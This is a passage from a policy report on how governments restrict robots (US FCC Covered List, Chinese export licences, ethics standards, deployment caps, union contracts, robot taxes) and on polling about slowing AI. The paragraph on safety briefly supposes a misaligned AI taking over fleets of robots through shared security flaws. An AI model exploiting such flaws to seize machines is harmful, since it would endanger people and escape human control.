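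A limit on new robots would also not stop existing ones from getting better software. If a much stronger control model appeared in 2028, owners could install it immediately on several hundred thousand existing robots, although many would be too small for heavy work. The best argument for passing a cap before production reaches it is that few businesses depend on humanoids yet, so few would oppose it. But legislators would have to set the cap without knowing how useful the robots will become, and a future government under pressure from employers could easily raise it.

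## Rules that already restrict robots

Governments and unions already restrict robots, mostly through rules on which machines companies may sell or use. Only a few rules limit how many.

| Measure | Main aim | Limit on numbers? | How companies responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bar on new foreign-made mobile robots, July 2026 | National security and domestic production | No | Sought exemptions; Chinese makers looked to Europe |
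| China's export licences, from 29 December 2026 | Control of military uses | No | Too early to tell |
| China's planned ethics standard | Privacy and users' wellbeing | No | Leading makers helped with the draft |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Safety | No | Too early to tell |
| San Francisco's delivery-robot permits, 2017 | Safe pavements | Nine in the whole city | Grew elsewhere |
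| California's suspension of Cruise, 2023 | Road safety | Zero for one company | Cruise closed; its rival Waymo expanded |
| US East Coast port contract, 2025 | Jobs | Zero for fully automated machines | Kept the right to add partly automated cranes |

### The American bar on foreign robots

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC cannot authorise new equipment on its "Covered List", which names products that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies sent the FCC a finding on foreign-made robots, and the FCC (2026) added the robots to the list the next day. The agencies feared that foreign governments could take control of the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans. According to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced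 Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, the agencies cited a case in which someone gained remote access to thousands of robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000.

The rule covers far more than humanoids. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, it applies to machines that move over the ground at a distance from their operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any dock, and have sensors, a network connection and control software. This includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, but not fixed factory arms, cars, drones or medical devices.

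A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65 percent of the cost of its parts, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. Robots that an American company assembles in Texas would count as foreign if imports made up 40 percent of the cost of their parts. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, by lawyers at Morrison Foerster, says the rule is widely understood to target China, although it applies to every country.

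The rule does not limit how many robots companies can import or sell. The FCC (2026) explained in a fact sheet that companies can keep importing and selling any model it has already authorised, owners can keep their robots, and federal agencies can buy whatever they like. Authorised robots can also keep receiving software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. A Chinese company with a popular authorised model could sell a million units but could not replace that model with a better one.

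Companies can apply for an exemption from the Department of War, and the government wants to see a plan for moving production to the United States. The first two exemptions went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawnmowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Neither has an end date, but each lasts only while the company keeps to its plan (Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward for Manufacturers*). Five more companies had exemptions by late October, four of them American (Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026)). The FCC also gave the chipmaker Intel a one-year waiver so that the rule would not disrupt its factories (Reuters's *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026)).

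All this suggests that Washington wants more American robots, not fewer robots overall. On 28 October President Trump ordered trade negotiations over robots and their parts. In the same proclamation, he raised the possibility of a programme to encourage investment in American production, and of tariffs or quotas if the talks do not satisfy him (Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026)). A quota would limit only the number of imports.

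In the short term, the rule may slow the American industry it is supposed to help. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) notes that American software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots to develop AI for the physical world. The effect on Chinese makers looks smaller. In Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*, Lian Jye Su of Omdia expects it to be "minimal" overall, because many of them had low hopes for the American market and were already looking to Europe.

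### China's export licences

From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters need a licence to sell certain legged robots abroad. A robot needs one if it meets any one of the thresholds that China's Ministry of Commerce set out in *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026).

| Feature | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg with battery, or 65 kg without | Same |
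| Works reliably at | 55°C or hotter, or −30°C or colder | Same |
| Communication | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Longest jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Highest climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

However, the hardware rule exempts two-legged robots unless they can be combined into a machine that it does cover. Companies can therefore export most finished humanoids from China freely, whatever their weight or speed. The rule mainly targets large robot dogs. It also covers joints designed for the controlled robots if they produce more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of their weight. A joint just above both limits would weigh about 2 kilograms and could hold up about 40 kilograms at the end of a half-metre arm.

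The controls on software and know-how matter more for humanoids because they apply to technology designed for any legged robot, including operating systems, simulators, systems for training control models, and the design of hands and arms. Foreign companies can still buy Chinese humanoids but may need Beijing's permission to learn how to build them.

The ministry told Global Times that the controlled items have clear military uses and that it will approve applications that meet the requirements (*China to impose export controls on certain legged robots*). Analysts quoted in HeadTopics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* expect a limited effect, partly because many of Unitree's robot dogs are too small and light to need a licence. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that Unitree's shares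 still fell by as much as 9.2 percent.

Exporters must also report the specifications of robots that come close to a threshold without reaching it, and customs officers can hold a shipment if they doubt the declaration. These rules discourage a company from advertising a top speed of 19 km/h for a robot that can reach 25 km/h, so they would be useful to anyone designing a cap.

### Ethics and safety standards

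On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The ministry was asking for comments on its plan to write the standard (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*), although some reports describe the proposal as a set of draft rules. The comment period ran from 3 to 9 December and also covered plans for eight other mandatory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety.

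Under the plan, robots would have to remind people that they are robots for as long as they are switched on. They could not encourage users to depend on them emotionally, and users would have to confirm any intimate contact first. Owners would have to be able to switch off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. Nothing in the plan would stop companies from selling robots. Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft it, according to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, and companies seldom help write rules that would stop them from selling their products.

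The plan also requires each robot to carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter. The stated purpose is accountability, but the identifiers could also support a national register. Broader draft guidelines from August would standardise how companies define, assign and read such identifiers (周 (2026), in *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见*). They call for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including a way of grading robots by ability.

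Europe's main rule is the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's dangers before they sell it, including dangers from possible changes in its software. If machine learning controls a safety function and can keep changing the machine's behaviour, an independent body has to assess it. Autonomous mobile machines must let a supervisor stop them remotely. The regulation does not limit how many robots a manufacturer can sell if it meets these requirements.

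Engineers usually make a factory arm safe in an emergency by cutting its power, but a robot that balances on two legs falls over without power, a problem older safety standards did not have to solve. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall toppled over, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 25 km/h. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main standard for industrial robots in 2025, and a separate group has been drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that must keep balancing to stay upright.

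Safety standards could slow deployment for a while if regulators barred uncertified humanoids from working near people. Once humanoids were certified, the standards would probably speed up deployment by making each installation cheaper.

### Cities and states that limited numbers

In December 2017 San Francisco passed one of the few rules that cap the number of robots. Companies needed a permit to test delivery robots on pavements, and the city allowed at most three robots per company and nine in total. Robots had to stay in certain industrial areas, travel no faster than 3 miles per hour and have a person nearby. Norman Yee, the city supervisor behind the rule, had first proposed a complete ban to protect pedestrians.

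San Francisco's cap kept delivery robots rare in the city for years, but it did not hold back the industry. Starship, one of the largest companies, had already helped persuade Virginia to legalise delivery robots, and it grew mainly on university campuses. By 2025 it had more than 2,000 robots, over 200 times San Francisco's limit.

California has also restricted individual driverless-car companies. In August 2023, after one of Cruise's robotaxis collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. In October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about 6 metres. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what happened.

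Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. Its owner, General Motors, closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and had about 1,000 robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area by November 2025, several times as many as Cruise ever ran there. The department could enforce its limit easily because every car needed a permit and Cruise had to report crashes. But it was regulating Cruise's conduct, so a safer company was free to take over the market.

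### Union contracts

The clearest limits meant to protect jobs come from unions. In October 2024, dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas went on strike for three days over pay and automation. In February 2025, their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a six-year contract that bans machinery working without any human interaction. Employers can add partly automated cranes but, according to press accounts, must hire a worker for each one.

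The ban seems to have made a difference. On the West Coast, where a 2008 contract gave employers the right to automate, some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now move containers with driverless vehicles. But East Coast dockworkers have two advantages that most workers who might face humanoids lack: a port can't move to another country, and a strike there holds up a large share of American trade.

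In January 2026, the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea said it would not allow a single humanoid robot into the factories where its members work without an agreement. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, and plans to use Atlas first at a plant in the US state of Georgia, from 2028. A union can keep robots out of its members' factories, but the company can still use them elsewhere.

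### Robot taxes

A tax on robots would discourage companies from buying them but wouldn't limit how many they could buy. Economists usually justify such a tax by its effect on wages. In their models, robots replace people in routine jobs and make other workers more productive, which widens the wage gap between the two groups. Income tax can narrow the gap, but high rates also discourage people from working. A small robot tax keeps some demand for routine workers and lets the government rely less on income tax. It also makes production less efficient, so the best rate balances that loss against the benefits.

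The best robot tax rates in these models are low. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) estimated the best American tax at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. Uwe Thuemmel (2023) also found a small positive rate for the United States, with small benefits, and found that both the rate and the benefits fall almost to zero as robots become cheaper. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) concluded that a tax makes sense only while today's routine workers are still in the labour force, because younger people can train for other jobs. Once those workers retire, the best rate in their model is zero.

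Such a tax would barely slow adoption. A 3.7 percent tax would add about $1,000 to the price of a $27,000 robot. If the robot would otherwise pay for itself in five months, the tax would lengthen that period by five and a half days. The tax would have to be 100 percent to double the payback period.

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) make a stronger case for changing the tax system. They calculate that the United States taxes labour at over 25 percent but equipment and software at only about 5 percent, so a company may automate a job even when a person could do it more cheaply before tax. They mainly propose taxing labour less and capital more. These findings are of little use to a government making rules for robots run by AGI, because the models assume that robots leave plenty of work for people to move into, and AGI might change that.

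Governments have barely tried robot taxes. In 2017 the European Parliament rejected the idea, and South Korea slightly reduced its tax break for automation, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax. South Korea still had about one industrial robot for every ten factory workers in 2023, the highest ratio in the world, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

### Do governments ever restrict robots to slow adoption?

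Governments can evidently restrict robots when they want to. The FCC used an existing law and acted within a day of receiving the agencies' finding. But its reasons were security and trade, China's were security and users' wellbeing, and Europe's and California's were mainly safety. Where a government protected an industry, it protected its own robot makers rather than the workers robots might replace. China created a tariff category for "intelligent bionic robots" in January 2026 to support trade in them, and most trading partners pay no duty, according to Shenzhen Daily's *New tariff categories added to boost high-tech trade* (2026).

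Some politicians have opposed automation to protect jobs. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, has said since 2017 that he will not allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. California's legislature voted in 2023 and 2024 to require a human in heavy driverless trucks, with support from the Teamsters union, but Governor Newsom vetoed both bills. Trump backed the dockworkers in December 2024, writing that the savings from automation were "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm it causes for American Workers". A large enough loss of jobs could lead to much stronger rules.

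Governments also find it easier to keep out foreign products than to limit domestic companies. Most of the costs of the FCC's rule fall on manufacturers abroad, who can't vote in American elections. The costs of a cap meant to slow adoption would fall on domestic employers, who would complain to their representatives. The existing rules are therefore good evidence that a cap is legally and technically possible, but they do little to show that a government would pass one.

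### What a deployment cap would need

A cap on robots must define which machines count. The FCC's definition would include millions of vacuum cleaners. China's export rule counts only machines with legs, so a company could avoid a cap that used this definition by mounting the same arms and torso on wheels. The August guidelines define a humanoid partly by its human-like form, which a designer could also change. A better definition would count machines by what they can do, for example any mobile robot that can lift more than a few kilograms and learn new tasks through software. This would include the legless robots that carmakers are trying.

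A cap also requires a register. China's planned identifier would supply each robot's code, but owners would also have to report where each robot works and when they sell or scrap it. Countries already do this for cars, and the United States alone registers more than 280 million vehicles. Police can check a number plate on the road, but many robots will work indoors. Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales and repair records. For robots in homes, the register should hold as little information as possible, since burglars and secret police could exploit a live record of the robots' locations.

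Singapore has shown how the permits could work. Since 1990, anyone registering a car there has had to bid for a ten-year certificate, and the government decides how many to issue. It has allowed no growth in the number of private cars since 2018. Certificates have at times cost more than S$100,000, often more than the car itself. Separate categories for cars, goods vehicles and motorcycles stop wealthy drivers from outbidding delivery firms.

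A robot cap could likewise have separate permits for care, factories, warehouses and public streets, so a city could admit robots to nursing homes while keeping them out of shops. Each permit would have to name a site, because otherwise a company could buy a robot for a nursing home and send it to a warehouse. Auctioning the permits would also raise money, which the government could spend on workers who lose their jobs.

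A cap on the number of robots weakens as robots improve, much as a compute cap weakens as algorithms improve. If a city permits 1,000 robots that run day and night at a quarter of human speed, they do as much work as 1,050 people working 40 hours a week. If a software update brings them up to human speed, the same 1,000 robots do the work of 4,200 people. To keep the amount of robot work constant, the city would have to cut the number of permits to 250. It could do this gradually by issuing permits that expire after perhaps two or three years, and issuing fewer each time.

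The hardest part of capping robots is preventing companies from substituting other machines. A factory that can't get permits for humanoids could install fixed arms and conveyor belts, and a cap that also covered those would restrict machinery that factories have used for decades. A rule that tied permits to staffing would avoid some of this problem. For example, a company allowed one robot for every 20 employees would lose permits if it dismissed people. The crane clause in the port contract follows similar reasoning. But a growing company could still avoid hiring, and regulators would have to stop it from moving its robots to a subsidiary or contractor.

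Foreign competition is an even harder problem for a cap, because a country that limited robots in its own factories could still import goods that robots made elsewhere, unless it also taxed those imports. A cap would be more effective for work that must be done on site, such as cleaning, delivery and nursing, but this includes the jobs in which ageing countries have the worst labour shortages.

### Whether a cap would be worth having

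Supporters of a cap on robots can cite evidence that robots have reduced employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American regions between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. In Germany, however, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots displaced. Both studies concern fixed robot arms in a few industries. General-purpose robots could enter service jobs too, so Germany's experience is less reassuring. A cap would give displaced workers more time to retrain or retire, and a government more time to decide how to support them.

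Safety is a weaker reason for a cap. Regulators should respond to dangerous robots by requiring better ones, and the number of robots hardly matters if each is safe. The number matters more for loss of control, because many robots may share one flaw. In September 2025, security researchers published a way to take over several Unitree models through Bluetooth, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. A hacker or a misaligned AI could do more harm with a million such machines than with a thousand. Better security would reduce this risk at a lower economic cost than a cap, but it might not stop an AI that finds flaws faster than engineers do.

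A cap would do less to address Binder's worry that a state might stop needing its citizens, because it would probably exempt police and military robots.

The strongest objection to limiting robots is that if they could help wash, lift and feed people, limits would leave some of the elderly without help. Japan's health ministry estimates that by 2040 the country will need 570,000 more care workers than it had in 2022. So far, the evidence that robots can do this work is mixed. Karen Eggleston and colleagues (2021) found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more staff and had less trouble keeping them. The anthropologist James Wright, who watched care workers use robots in a Japanese nursing home, found that the machines often created extra work and ended up in storage. Separate permits for care robots would answer much of this objection, but would also let robots into one of the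 largest sources of future jobs.

Limiting robots would also slow productivity growth. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) estimated that industrial robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. A country that gave up a similar gain for ten years would be about 3.6 percent poorer than it could have been, and the loss would be larger if new robots are better than the ones in the study.

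A country that restricts robots might also lose the industry. Robot makers need experience in real workplaces, so they tend to go where customers can use their machines, as the delivery companies did when San Francisco set its limit. The loss would be large for China, which has most of the makers, and for the United States, which wants more of them. A country that imports its robots has less to lose, and could wait to issue many permits until other countries had learned which jobs robots do well.

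## What the public and experts say they want and expect

Opinion polls suggest that most Americans would support politicians who wanted to slow AI. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Sixty-three percent said too quickly, 19 percent about right and 2 percent too slowly, while 16 percent were not sure. An Associated Press-NORC poll in October found almost the same, with 64 percent saying "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The summer's attacks by AI agents therefore don't seem to have changed many minds about the pace, though the pollsters worded their questions differently.

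The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in summer 2023, and was again 52 percent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). A 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up (Vox, *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*). A majority has apparently wanted a slowdown for three years, so public support has not been enough to produce one.

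### Slowing down or stopping

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in September what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent of respondents said the companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent said the companies should slow down. Another 14 percent preferred the present pace and 5 percent a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

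Three other pollsters asked about a halt that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey, The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) on a survey for Politico, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* on a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm.

| Pollster | Sample | What people could support | Support |
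|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for CBS | 2,051 adults | Stopping AI completely | "Very few" |
| Quinnipiac | Adults nationwide | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, with slowing down as another choice | 30% |
| Public First for Politico | 2,064 adults | Pausing more advanced models, or else continuing | 48%, with 31% for continuing and 22% unsure |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders–Casar bill: a pause until rules exist and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68%, with 25% opposed |

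Opinion can't have changed this much within a month, so differences in the questions must explain most of the range. More people support a halt when it has a stated purpose and a way to end, and fewer do when they can choose a slowdown instead. Probably about a third of Americans prefer a halt, and many more would accept one if the only alternative were to continue as before.

Questions with two choices can also exaggerate agreement. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to a rapid one meant to keep ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In an Axios Harris poll that year, 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 percent favoured speed despite mistakes (The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025)). The mention of mistakes may have increased the majority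 in the Axios Harris poll, since few people will say they favour them.

Support for slowing AI development crosses party lines, but perhaps less than it did. In a YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 1 June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By the October AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Trump came out against a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him. But different organizations ran the polls, and CBS found in September that views did not closely follow party.

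### Slower, but ahead of China

Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80 percent supported keeping safety rules even if development slowed. These results are weaker than they look, because people who already want slower development give up nothing by agreeing.

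In February, Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), and they chose rules on AI even if that meant losing the lead to China. Yet most people in the CBS survey thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 percent put safety before staying ahead and 69 percent said it was important to keep competing with China, so at least half must have said both.

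People can consistently hold both views if they want the two countries to slow down together, or if they want America to slow down enough to give up only part of its lead. But many don't know America has a lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that 36 percent said China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Voters who think America is already behind have little reason to accept a slowdown that China does not join.

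These questions also leave out the possible downsides of restraint, such as a smaller pension fund or a cancer drug that arrives three years late. Most people in the CBS survey expected AI to help with medical and scientific breakthroughs, so a campaign against a slowdown could appeal to that expectation.

Voters also disagree about who should slow AI development. In a Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Pew found that 67 percent of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 74 percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust strengthens the case for outside inspectors, but it could also make people doubt any regulator that Congress creates.

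### The October 2025 statement

Most polls about superintelligence come from organisations that want to restrict it. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. A year later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

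The institute also published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

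More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. No chief executive of a leading AI company had signed it at launch. The list shows that people with very different politics can agree on a ban, but the signers were self-selected, so it can't show how common their view is among scientists or anyone else. The employees who signed July's *Pacing the Frontier* were also self-selected.

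The two conditions make the prohibition easier to support than a permanent ban, but the statement doesn't say who would decide when the conditions had been met. Showing public buy-in would presumably require polls or a vote. Since support for a halt varied from 30 to 68 percent in polls taken in the same month, whoever wrote the question could strongly influence the answer.

### What AI researchers want

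AI researchers also seem far from a consensus on how fast AI should advance. In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate than the current one, 27 percent chose the current rate, and 38 percent chose a faster one. The question assumed that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing to a rival does not explain why most did not choose a slower rate.

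In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, about 70 percent of 475 respondents, mostly researchers, disagreed that research aimed at AGI should be halted until there is a way to control it fully. Some of those who disagreed might support a halt with a less demanding condition than full control.

Both surveys predate the 2026 attacks and the rapid growth in AI systems doing AI research, which may have changed some researchers' minds. They still suggest that researchers are less keen on a slowdown than the public is. A Pew Research Center survey (2025) also found that 47 percent of American AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 percent of the public. But similar shares of both groups, 56 percent of the experts and 58 percent of the public, worried more that the government would do too little to regulate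 AI than that it would do too much.

AI experts have a financial and professional interest in AI's progress, which may bias them towards faster development. They also know more about AI than the public does. Neither fact shows which group is right about the pace, and a survey of AI researchers is not evidence of whether governments could enforce a treaty.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of about a third across all the countries and 16 percent in South Korea.

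British opinion looks closer to American opinion. In a late 2024 survey of about 3,500 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88 percent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 percent favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans.

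In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos did not ask how fast AI should develop, and its online sample in China is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. But the result gives no sign of public pressure on Beijing to slow AI development.

### Robots

Pollsters have asked far less about limiting robots. The most direct question is from Pew's 2017 survey of 4,135 American adults, in which 58 percent said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. Eighty-five percent favoured restricting machines to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for people, and 59 percent said they would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a family member. Few respondents had seen a useful humanoid,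 so their answers may not predict how they would react to one.

Voters are more cautious about outright bans. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Respondents opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which he says already have the most exposure to AI. If familiarity with automation makes people want to restrict it, support for limits could grow as robots reach shops and nursing homes.

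In a 2024 European Union survey, 62 percent of respondents had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace. The question asked about both technologies together, so the result doesn't show whether people view them differently.

Many people who want AI to slow down evidently don't want strict limits on robots. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent of adults wanted AI companies to stop or slow down, but in most industries, fewer than half of voters in a separate sample would ban automation. If the two samples represent the same public, at least 27 percent want a slowdown but would not support a ban in any given one of those industries. A cap on robot deployment is milder than a ban, so more of the people who want a slowdown might support one.

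### How much voters care

AI looks like a major political issue when pollsters ask about it on its own. In March 2026, 66 percent of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, the same share as were concerned about Iran getting a nuclear bomb (Fox News, 2026). In May, 77 percent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But people can call every issue urgent, so these questions don't show how they would rank AI against other issues.

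In Jain's survey, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. 25 percent thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so about 2 percent both expected extinction and prioritised AI. The other 4 percent who prioritised AI must have had different reasons, such as jobs.

Jain conducted the survey before the July attacks, but voters in November also had other priorities. About 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). The remaining 3 in 10 were split among AI, immigration, health care and all other issues.

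Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one built nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Limits on construction may win votes more easily than limits on AI training, because people can see where a data centre is built and it affects the electricity bills of those who live nearby.

Weak support for slowing AI can quickly become strong. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Mass layoffs or a serious attack might shift opinion on AI in the same way. Support could also fall if a slowdown became policy and voters noticed its downsides.

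### Whether people expect a pause

Most Americans expect developers to build superhuman AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's survey. People who want superintelligence prohibited but think it is inevitable may see little point in campaigning against it.

Professional forecasters and prediction platforms have focused far more on when AGI will arrive than on whether governments will delay it. A useful forecast of a pause has to specify who stops, what they stop and for how long. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would count under a loose definition, but no pause so far would meet one that required a treaty with a compute cap.

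Even a well-defined forecast would not measure feasibility, because forecasters also have to guess whether leaders will try. A 5 percent chance of a treaty by 2030 could mean that nobody could enforce a treaty, or that it would work but neither president wants it. Forecasts can also affect the outcome. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate only if it expects the other to, a widely believed prediction that no agreement is coming would make one harder to reach.
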